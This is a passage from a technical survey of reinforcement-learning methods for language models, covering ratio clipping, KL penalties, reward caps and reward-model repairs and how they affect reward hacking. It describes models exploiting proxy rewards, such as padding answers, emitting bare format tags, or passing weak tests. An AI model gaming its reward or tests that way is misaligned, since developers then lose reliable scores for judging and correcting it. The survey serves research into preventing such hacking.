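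Fontana and colleagues also proved that multiplying every reward by the same positive number barely changes the updates of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The result holds for methods that subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by its spread, provided that training has no KL penalty and the small constant Adam adds to its denominator is negligible. Some reinforcement learning code sets this constant to 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸, which can make the reward scale matter again. With a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by ten has roughly the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten.

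This invariance offers no protection against a single outlier, because a common factor does not change that sample's share of the gradient.

### Heavy-tailed gradients in simulated robots

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues had earlier measured which factor produces the outliers. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), they trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks with 30 random seeds and recorded each sample's gradient. They measured how extreme the largest gradients were with kurtosis, a statistic that grows when a few values lie far from the rest.

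The gradients at the first step on each batch became more heavy-tailed as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the heavy tail, so the advantages were its only source. Positive advantages had no heavy tail. The extreme advantages were mostly negative, because the critic overestimated the reward of some actions that turned out badly.

At later steps on the same batch, the ratios became a second source of the gradients' heavy tail. These robots choose their movements from a normal distribution, and a small change in its width is enough to produce extreme ratios. According to a formula that Garg and colleagues quote, even a 20 percent increase in the policy's standard deviation gives the ratios infinite kurtosis. The researchers then added PPO's safeguards one by one to the recorded gradients. Ratio clipping removed much of the tail that came from the ratios but did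 not change the outliers among the advantages.

They also clipped the negative advantages directly, with a threshold tuned for each task, and performance improved on five of the eight tasks. In another test, they replaced all of PPO's clipping with a robust average, which splits the batch into blocks and takes a kind of median of the blocks' gradients. On seven tasks, this performed much better than PPO without clipping and nearly as well as standard PPO.

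The study supports limiting advantages to stabilize training, but its outliers were large negative advantages, while a newly found exploit has a large positive one. Clipping only negative advantages would leave that exploit's weight unchanged. A median over blocks could suppress an exploit that appears in one block, but not one that appears in most of them.

### Wider ranges for unlikely tokens

A limit on the ratio allows unlikely tokens a smaller increase in probability than likely ones, and most of the many thousands of tokens a language model chooses among are very unlikely. With a threshold of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before PPO masks it. The upper limit never applies to a token with probability 0.9, because its probability cannot reach 1.08. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, attributes a rapid loss of entropy in early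 training runs to this difference. In those runs, many answers to the same question became nearly identical.

*DAPO* raised the upper threshold to 1.28 but kept the lower one at 0.8, because lowering it would have let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens toward zero. With the wider range, the model's entropy stayed higher and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 36 to 38 percent. The paper's full set of changes raised the score from 30 to 50 percent, so the wider range accounts for a small part of the gain.

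The same change also allows larger updates toward rare exploits. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO because it allows a large update when the model finds a rare success, such as a bug fix that passes all tests. The wider range allows an equally large update if the fix passes because it exploits a weakness in the tests.

### One ratio for the whole answer

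Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, objected to separate ratios for each token. Importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but a batch usually contains only one sampled token for each position in each answer. They argue that the ratios then add noise instead of correcting the mismatch, and that this noise builds up over long answers. Their algorithm, GSPO, gives all the tokens of an answer the same ratio:

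s = ( π_new(answer) / π_old(answer) )^(1/T)

Here T is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If s leaves the allowed range in the rewarded direction, GSPO masks the entire answer. Averaging keeps s close to 1, so the allowed range is far narrower, from 0.9997 to 1.0004.

Alibaba's researchers tested GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. After a single update, about 10 percent of the experts chosen for the same answer changed, which made the tokens' probability ratios jump. GRPO needed a workaround that reused the old choice of experts, but GSPO trained stably without it. GSPO also learned faster than GRPO, even though it masked about a hundred times as many tokens.

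A later test with the same model suggests that masking matters more than weighting samples by the ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from the sample weights but kept GSPO's rule for masking whole answers, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

Because GSPO averages over the whole answer, a longer answer can gain more probability before GSPO masks it. At the upper threshold of 1.0004, an answer of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as likely, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times. If a reward hack depends on one decisive token and the other tokens' probabilities do not change, that token can account for all the growth. In the longer answer, its probability could rise from 0.01 to about 0.55 in a single batch before GSPO masks the answer.

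### A penalty for drift

A mask stops a sample from pushing the policy further but does not pull the policy back. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds this pull by penalizing the KL divergence between the policy that produced the batch and the current policy. The usual KL penalty instead measures the distance from a fixed reference model. This drift penalty starts again from zero with each new batch, so it slows the policy's movement without tying it to its starting point.

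CPGD also replaces the ratio in the objective with its logarithm. The gradient of log r · A is A · ∇ log π, so a sample's weight in the gradient no longer grows with its ratio. CPGD keeps the clip, which zeroes the gradient in the same cases as in PPO.

Liu and colleagues compared ten methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about text and images, all without a penalty for diverging from the reference model. GRPO collapsed partway through training, with or without its ratio clip. Adding either the second clip from dual-clip PPO or the drift penalty kept training stable. However, the second clip frequently left badly scored samples with no gradient.

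Two of the methods had neither a ratio in the objective nor a clip, and both learned to exploit the reward. Their answers shrank to trivial outputs, such as the opening reasoning tag alone, which earned the reward for correct formatting without any attempt at the problem. One had the drift penalty, so the penalty alone did not prevent the exploit. The matching methods with a clip kept reasoning, although the clip affected only about 1 percent of the ratios.

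This is direct evidence that clipping the ratio can keep a model from finding an exploit, at least during one training run. Liu and colleagues think the unclipped updates were too aggressive. Clipping could help if honest answers become common and well rewarded before the model settles on the shortcut. But the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and the clipped runs might have found the exploit with more training.

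### Why the clip does not bound the advantage

PPO's objective is A · min(r, 1.2) for a positive advantage A and A · max(r, 0.8) for a negative one. The size of the advantage does not change the ratio at which the gradient becomes zero. Wherever the gradient is not zero, an advantage fifty times as large gives a gradient fifty times as large. Trust-region theory accounts for the size of the advantages by making the penalty coefficient C proportional to the largest absolute advantage, whereas PPO keeps the same clipping range.

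The clip limits how long a sample can keep pushing its own probability in the rewarded direction within one batch. If the steps are small enough for the ratio to stop near the threshold, a rewarded token can become about 20 percent more likely per batch. Each new batch resets the ratio to 1, so this growth compounds. The probability of a token that begins an exploit could rise from 0.01 to 0.50 in 22 batches, or in 16 with DAPO's threshold of 1.28.

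An exploit with a starting probability of 0.0001 would take 47 batches with the standard threshold, only 25 more than one that starts at 0.01. This assumes that every batch contains the exploit and raises its probability by the full amount. Large batches make the first assumption more plausible. *DAPO* samples 8,192 answers per batch, and if each had a 0.0001 chance of containing the exploit, it would appear in more than half of the batches from the start.

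## Training on random rewards: what clipping itself teaches

If a coin flip decides each reward, no kind of answer earns more than any other on average, so the rewards contain no information about the task. Any consistent change in the policy must then come from the algorithm. Training on random rewards can therefore separate the side effects of the ratio clip from the effects of the reward.

### Gains from coin flips

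Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. They sampled 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, took eight optimizer steps on each batch and used no KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

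The probability of a reward made little difference to the result. Runs that rewarded 70, 30 or even 0.1 percent of answers also gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. When no answer got a reward, every advantage was zero, so training did not change the model.

The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI improved little or got worse. Even the Qwen model gained little on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

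Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61 percent of those answers right, but only 28 percent of the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, nearly half of the gain.

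Much of the gain was also possible without training. Making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python added 15 points, and putting Latin placeholder text before the question added 19. The low starting score therefore partly reflects a poor prompt, and the rise after training is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics.

### How the clip gives noise a direction

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so with coin-flip rewards a correct answer has a negative advantage as often as a positive one. Without clipping, the resulting updates cancel on average, so the fact that correct answers were common cannot explain the gains.

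The clip breaks the symmetry because it masks a token only if its ratio has moved in the direction its advantage pushes it. Suppose the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the allowed range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows a token's average weight in the gradient at a later step on the same batch.

| Probability when sampled | Current probability | Ratio | Average weight without clip | Average weight with clip |
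|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0 | +0.35 |

When an unlikely token's probability has risen to 0.03, clipping removes the updates that would raise it further and keeps those that lower it, so the average update lowers it. When a token's probability has fallen below the clipping range, the average update raises it. In both cases, clipping pulls the policy back toward the one that produced the batch.

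But clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A likely token's probability cannot rise above the clipping range, so clipping can only push it up. An unlikely token's probability can exceed the range after a small rise, and clipping then pushes it down. Shao and colleagues argue that this difference gradually moves probability toward whatever the model already tends to do. In the Qwen model that was code reasoning, which happened to go with correct answers.

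They tested the explanation by disabling the clip in three ways. One removed it from the training code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch got a single optimizer step and every ratio stayed at 1. With the clip, the model improved consistently across random seeds and the average probability of its tokens rose, but without it the model did not improve on average.

These controls are imperfect, however. The runs with changed batch sizes made only one eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift for any reason. The runs with the clip removed from the code varied widely, and some reached high accuracy anyway. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, then presented the clipping bias as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

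### A repetition with the opposite result

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same Qwen model on random rewards with similar settings but a different prompt. In their runs, accuracy often improved without the clip and could decline with it. The clip was active on at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction the clip makes to it. They concluded that clipping bias does not cause the gains.

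The runs are better evidence for this conclusion than the calculation, which compares absolute sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is positive as often as negative, so its sum over n answers grows only with the square root of n. A bias one seventeenth of the size that always points the same way grows in proportion to n, so it would equal that sum after about 290 answers, and a batch contains more than a thousand. The real correction is less steady, but a small bias could still matter over a long run.

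Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family, in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Without the clip, random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply. The model also improved with the clip, which here played its usual role of keeping training stable.

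Their own explanation is that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. In a group of 16 answers with n correct ones, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined n(16 − n)/16 above the group mean. Random rewards, on average, take all of this away from the correct answers. The amount is 4 when half the answers are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are, so more accurate models lose less and their training fluctuates less. But since the correct answers keep no advantage on average, nothing in this explanation pushes the policy toward them. It can explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

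A third explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, cites a test that gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6 percent of the problems and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8 percent. The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

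### Why the two bounds move entropy in opposite directions

The effect of clipping on entropy is better established than its effect on accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model on random rewards, its entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Without the clip, entropy rises because of the shape of the entropy curve. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and takes one with probability 0.95, so its entropy is 0.20. Lowering that action's logit by 1 raises the entropy to 0.38, but raising the logit by 1 lowers the entropy only to 0.09. Random pushes in both directions therefore increase entropy on average. Chen and colleagues showed that this holds for small steps whenever the more likely action has a probability above 0.824. Closer to an even split, random pushes reduce entropy.

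Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect of each clipping bound. Their argument starts from language models usually giving one token most of the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before training, and at 92 percent after 360 steps.

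When one token has most of the probability, the upper clipping bound affects only the unlikely alternatives. It removes positive updates to alternatives that have already become more likely. Under random rewards, the remaining updates are negative on average, so they return probability to the dominant token and lower entropy.

The lower bound removes negative updates to alternatives that have become less likely. The remaining updates to these alternatives are positive on average, so they restore some of their probability, which raises entropy.

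With clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper bound has the larger effect and entropy falls. One likely reason is that a sample's weight grows with its ratio, so the samples masked at the top, with ratios above 1.2, carry more weight than those masked at the bottom, with ratios below 0.8.

The proofs assume a simplified policy, with a separate logit for every token in every context, and a single sampled update before the clip acts. Park and colleagues therefore also tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the AdamW optimizer and true rewards. They copied the model after one update and changed only the clip for the next. In that single update, the upper bound lowered entropy slightly, by about 0.0015, and the lower bound raised it by about 0.0006.

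How entropy changes depends on whether the policy already favors some tokens over others. Random rewards left entropy roughly constant in a freshly initialized model, which samples tokens almost uniformly. In pretrained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, random rewards with the standard clip lowered entropy every time. Falling entropy therefore cannot by itself explain why accuracy rose mainly in Qwen models, because becoming more predictable helps only if the favored behavior is a good one.

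The bounds also matter when the rewards are accurate. Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and measured how many test problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts. Averaged over four benchmarks, it solved 53.5 percent with both bounds, 58.5 percent without the upper one and 50.2 percent without the lower one. Removing the upper bound widened the range of solutions the model found but barely changed the accuracy of individual attempts, which was 38.2 percent instead of 38.0.

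### Training without the clip

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) asked whether GRPO needs the ratio clip. Their simplified algorithm, RGRA, drops the ratio and the clip but keeps the normalized group advantages and the KL penalty. It trained stably and beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons.

The margins were small. Average accuracy on five English-language mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.6 to 26.5 percent for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 37.3 to 38.3 percent for one with 1.5 billion. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters barely changed on these benchmarks, from 20.1 to 20.2 percent, and did worse than with GRPO on Chinese mathematics and on science questions.

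The setting also made it easy to train without a clip. Carrino and colleagues used 1,800 grade-school problems, limited answers to 512 tokens and updated only about a tenth as many parameters as the full model has. Their list of settings omits the clipping range and the number of optimizer steps per batch. If GRPO took only one step per batch, its clip never acted, so removing it could not have made a difference. The result shows that small models can learn simple mathematics without a ratio clip, but it does not extend to long runs that reuse each batch many times. The researchers did not test larger models because they lacked the hardware.

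Their experiments also show a failure that the clip did not prevent. In one variant, they kept the clip but set all negative advantages to zero, so training only reinforced answers that scored above average. The smallest model's answers shrank to a minimal length within 20 steps. Carrino and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the reward collapsed along with the length, so the model was not getting a high score. Training on raw rewards without a baseline also collapsed, even in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

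### If the preferred behavior is an exploit

None of the random-reward experiments involved cheating, so any implication for reward hacking is an inference. The clip favors likely tokens whether they begin an honest solution or an exploit. The upper bound therefore hinders an exploit while it is rare, but hinders the honest alternative once the exploit is the dominant choice.

Suppose a model starts 90 percent of its answers with a token that leads to an exploit and 2 percent with a token that leads to honest work. If both earn the same reward, the clip would on average move probability toward the exploit. If developers then fix the scoring rule so that only honest work earns a reward, the clip would slow the honest token's growth just as it slows that of a rare exploit. At 20 percent growth per batch, the honest token would need 18 batches to go from 2 percent to 50 percent. Low entropy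 would make this slower, because the policy would seldom sample the honest token.

The bias is probably small compared with the effect of a clear difference in reward, which pushes in the same direction on every batch, starting with the first step. The bias should matter most when the reward barely separates the exploit from honest work, or when noise hides the difference. Raising the upper clipping threshold allows larger updates toward rare exploits, but it would also make it easier for a model to move away from a common one.

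Shao and colleagues experimented with a fine-tuned OLMo model that had a bad but harmless habit. It wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, though it was right only 21 percent of the time with code and 40 percent without. Its accuracy fell when training rewarded any answer in the correct format. When the reward also required the answer to contain no Python, accuracy rose by 8.9 points. The training algorithm was the same in both cases, and the model improved because answers containing code no longer earned the reward.

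## Learned reward models: which settings reduced hacking

A program can check whether an answer contains Python, but not whether advice is helpful or a summary is faithful. To score qualities like these, developers train a reward model, a network that imitates human judgments, and use its scores as the proxy reward. Many of its mistakes are consistent, so the same exploit can earn a higher score in batch after batch.

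### How a policy exploits a reward model

Developers first show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a single number, R. Training minimizes

−log σ( R(preferred) − R(rejected) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other answer's, so the reward model learns any feature that helps predict people's choices, whether or not people cared about that feature. The loss also doesn't limit the score of an answer unlike any in the data.

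Length is one such feature. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect using OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. People had preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 70 percent of all pairs, but its agreement was 87 percent when they preferred the longer answer and only 39 percent when they preferred the shorter one.

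A policy can lengthen an answer far more easily than it can improve it. Length is also easy to measure, so researchers often use it to track reward hacking.

Other exploits are harder to measure. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma, a family of small Google models. One trained model, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms. Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised the Caribbean's beaches at length without comparing any prices.

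### Comparing models at equal length

*ODIN* tested which training settings reduce padding. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model whose answers initially averaged 220 tokens, on about 7,500 prompts. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 300 other prompts. The win score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

GPT-4 also tends to favor long answers, so padding could produce a high win score. The researchers therefore plotted each trained model's score against its average answer length and found the frontier, the best score reached at each length. A setting counts as an improvement if it raises this frontier. This method separates padding from quality, but it does not detect exploits that also raise GPT-4's scores without changing the length.

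### The KL penalty

The standard defense is to subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. With a penalty, the reward for answer y becomes

R(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The trained model and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so the penalty is zero and does not weaken an early update on an outlier. The penalty grows as an answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. Because the reference model stays fixed, the penalty limits the total effect of many updates, whereas PPO's clip resets with every batch.

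The policy with the highest expected reward after the penalty gives each answer a probability of

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model pads 1 percent of its answers, and padding raises the score by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the best policy pads 2.7 percent of its answers. With β = 0.02 it pads 60 percent, and with β = 0.005 practically all of them. The penalty can therefore keep an exploit rare indefinitely, but only if β is large enough for the size of the reward difference. It also holds back an honest improvement worth 0.1 by exactly as much.

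*ODIN* tested KL penalty weights (β) from 0.0025 to 0.02. Larger values kept answers from growing too long, but they also kept the policy close to the original model and lowered its win score. When the researchers also capped the reward, β made little difference.

Fu and colleagues got a more favorable result. When they raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the win rate rose. Their unrestrained runs ended in severe hacking, so a stronger penalty had more hacking to prevent.

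The KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The policy can then put a small probability on answers with extreme scores, which raises the average reward a lot but the KL divergence only a little. This problem, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso analyzed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), is one reason to limit the reward itself.

### The clip range and older samples

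*ODIN* predicted that a narrow clipping range for PPO's probability ratio would keep the policy from becoming overconfident in high-scoring answers, and tested ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on either side of 1. Without a reward cap, a narrower range raised the frontier by about 2.5 points. With a cap, there was no clear trend, as both 0.1 and 0.4 did better than 0.2.

They also tested whether training on older answers helps, since an earlier version of the policy should hack less. The policy generated 32, 64 or 256 answers at a time, and each update used 32 of them. With 64, half of the answers came from an outdated policy by the time training used them, and with 256, 87.5 percent did.

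Older samples led to longer answers than fresh samples did, and to lower win scores near the original length. The ratio clip has no effect on fresh samples, so the gain from a narrower clip range must have come from the runs with older samples. The narrower range may have undone part of the harm from reusing samples.

### A quadratic penalty instead of a clip

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, instead count reward hacking among the problems that clipping causes. They object that the clip does not restrain updates inside its range and cannot pull the policy back from outside it. Their method, CFPO, replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty. For a sample with ratio r and advantage A, it maximizes

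r · A − ( |A| / 2ε ) · (r − 1)²

The table compares a sample's weight in the gradient under the two objectives, for an advantage of +1 and ε = 0.2.

| Ratio | Weight with PPO's clip | Weight with CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −2.25 |

CFPO weakens the gradient as soon as the ratio rises above 1 and reverses it above 1.2, so it is a stricter limit than the clip. At the first step on a batch, the CFPO and clipped objectives have the same gradient, so neither shrinks an outlier at that step.

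Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model twice, once with the clip and once with the quadratic penalty. They used leave-one-out baselines and the default settings of a public code library. With the clip, the reward rose quickly and the answers grew longer. The reward rose more slowly with the penalty, and the length stayed stable.

| Test | Before training | Clip | CFPO |
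|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a model's answers with a fixed opponent's. The raw win rates were similar, but the clipped model lost most of its lead over the untrained model once the benchmark adjusted for length. The difference between the objectives persisted when the researchers removed the KL penalty.

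These results are compatible with *ODIN* because the two studies changed different things. *ODIN* varied the width of the clip and found that a narrower one could help, while Çağatan and colleagues kept the default width and replaced the clip with a stricter limit. In both studies, tighter control of the ratio was associated with less padding. Neither tested training with no limit on the ratio. Liu and colleagues did so in an earlier comparison, where both methods without a clip learned to exploit the format reward.

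CFPO may also reduce hacking partly because it optimizes more slowly. A policy that has gained less proxy reward has usually had less opportunity to exploit it, so comparing methods at equal proxy reward would be more informative than comparing them at the end of training.

CFPO's stricter limit helped an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when training reused the same answers many times. With 16 passes over each batch, the model's MATH-500 score fell from 75.6 to 8.0 percent with GRPO's clip, but was 75.8 percent with CFPO. The version without instruction tuning collapsed with both methods.

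### Reward clipping, from Atari to language models

Reward clipping was in use before it was applied to language models. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents on Atari games that award points on very different scales. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same learning rate would work for every game. The agents learned action values instead of following a policy gradient, but clipping rewards changes the objective in the same way for both methods.

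In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200. After clipping, each counts as 1, so the agent has no reason to chase a ghost if it can eat a pellet sooner. It learns to collect as many rewards as possible rather than score the most points.

Such a cap reduces the effect of one huge reward but not of many small ones. It would not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling, because every target it hit would still have earned a reward.

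Capping rewards can also make training more reliable. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) found in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* that heavily weighted velocity penalties made training more likely to fail in simulated robot control. They think this helps explain why reward clipping works.

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so a cap limits that score. Suppose a mediocre answer scores 1, a good one 1.5 and a padded one 3. A cap of 2 cuts the padded answer's lead over the good one from 1.5 to 0.5. A cap of 1.5 removes that lead and still favors the good answer over the mediocre one. A cap of 1 makes all three equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. The best cap depends on how high honest answers can score, which developers do not know in advance. No cap helps when padding lifts a mediocre answer from 1 to 1.5, because the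 good answer has the same score.

*ODIN* compared PPO runs with caps of 2 and 4 against runs with no cap, and a well-chosen cap raised the win score at lengths close to the original. A suitable cap also helped ReMax, which uses the score of a greedy answer as its baseline, but a cap of 1 hindered learning.

### Repairing the reward model

*ODIN* also tried penalizing the policy for every token. This raised the frontier too, but added another setting to tune. Even without it, the full PPO grid had 324 combinations of learning rate, KL penalty, clip range, reward cap and sample reuse. The best value of one setting often depended on the others, and the paper found no simple rule for choosing them, so it turned to removing the length bias from the reward instead.

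Their reward model has two output layers, called heads, on the same network. During training, the sum of the two heads' scores predicts which answer people preferred. Additional loss terms make one head's score correlate with answer length and keep the other's uncorrelated with it. The researchers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other head's score.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.2 percent, while the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01. For answers of at least 210 tokens, the repaired reward model gave a higher frontier than the ordinary one, even though the researchers had used more computation to tune the ordinary one. The raters in a small study, eight college students, also preferred answers from models trained with the repaired version.

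If padding no longer raises the score, repeated updates stop encouraging it. But developers can make this repair only if they know about the exploit and can measure it. The repair was also incomplete, because the new reward model was right on only 45 percent of the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

### Rewards that level off

Fu and colleagues later tested the same repair with a different model and dataset, and it failed. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and compared several defenses after one pass through the data. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, adjusted for length, with 50 percent meaning no improvement.

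| Method | Win rate | Length relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| *ODIN*'s two-headed reward model | 0% | 4.1 times |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

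The model trained with the two-headed reward model wrote the longest answers. Removing a correlation from the training data may not remove it from the unfamiliar answers a policy produces later.

The clipping method probably failed because its limits depended on the running mean of the scores. As the policy's scores rose, the limits rose too, so the exploit kept increasing the reward. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues capped scores at fixed values, such as 5. Lower caps reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate, much like a stronger KL penalty.

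The method in the last row of the table is their own, Preference as Reward (PAR). It uses the reward

σ( R − R_ref )

where R_ref is the score of the original model's answer to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the original one. By default, the researchers averaged over ten reference answers, but a single one worked about as well.

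The paper gives two reasons for this shape. The first is that PPO's critic has trouble predicting large rewards, and its errors lead to extreme advantages and overly large updates. Bounding the reward limits this problem. The paper proves that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, but at the experiments' value of 0.999 that limit is one million. A simpler and more useful limit is that a single score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

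The second reason is that high scores are less trustworthy than low ones. In their experiments, the estimated preference followed the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 over the reference answer, and followed it less closely beyond that. The sigmoid is steepest at a lead of zero, where training begins, and flattens as the lead grows. Raising the lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.011.

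Fu and colleagues tested the shape by shifting a steeper sigmoid to the right, so that the reward rose slowly at first and then leveled off abruptly. The policy improved less early on and later began to hack the reward. Versions that did not subtract a reference score also had lower win rates.

PAR always gives a higher-scoring answer a higher reward, so unlike a hard cap, it never completely removes the extra reward for an exploit. But it makes the KL penalty far more effective at high scores. These experiments used β = 0.005, at which one extra point of raw reward multiplies an answer's relative probability under the optimal policy by e²⁰⁰. PAR reduces that factor to about 10 if the point raises the answer's lead over the reference from 4 to 5. The factor is still e⁴⁶ if the point raises the lead from 0 to 1, so combining PAR with the KL penalty offers little protection against exploits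 with ordinary scores.

PAR kept a high win rate through a second pass over the data, while those of the two next-best methods fell. Fu and colleagues say this delays hacking and leaves more time to stop training. The win rate of the best checkpoint improved little.

The benefit of PAR also depended on the algorithm and the model. With PPO, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate fell to zero on the raw reward but stayed stable with PAR. The difference was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. A Llama model's win rate fell from 68 to 52 percent on the raw reward, and still fell with PAR, to about 62 percent. A Qwen model ended slightly better without PAR. GRPO also divides advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, so small differences between bounded rewards can become large advantages.

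### How easily an advantage changes sign

A cap treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one score is much more reliable than the other. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how reliable the sign of each answer's advantage is. If the sign is wrong, training reinforces a bad answer or discourages a good one.

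Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flips. The reward model's last layer computes a score from a list of numbers, h, that represents the answer. Each number is multiplied by a weight, and the products are added up. If h̄ is the average representation of the answers to the same prompt, an answer's advantage A is the weighted sum of h − h̄. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε can therefore change the advantage by at most ε · ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign has length

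Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

An answer has a small Δ if its score is close to the group's average or its representation h is far from the average h̄. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. This moves the advantage toward zero by ε · ‖h − h̄‖, and past zero if its size is smaller than that. With ε = 0.3, an answer with an advantage of 3 and a representation at distance 4 from the average keeps an advantage of 1.8. An answer with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 2 ends up at −0.1, so training slightly discourages it.

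The method sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of the advantages changes sign. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts, reversing 10 percent of the advantages did not help, while reversing 40 percent worked best.

Ono and colleagues measured hacking by using a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. They trained the proxy reward model on the stronger model's preferences, then used the stronger model to compare the policy's summaries with human-written ones. The Pythia model's win rate was 16 percent before reinforcement learning, 21 percent after GRPO without division by the group's spread, and 60 percent after SignCert-PO. The GRPO run had reached 56 percent before it declined, so stopping it at the right time would have recovered most of the difference.

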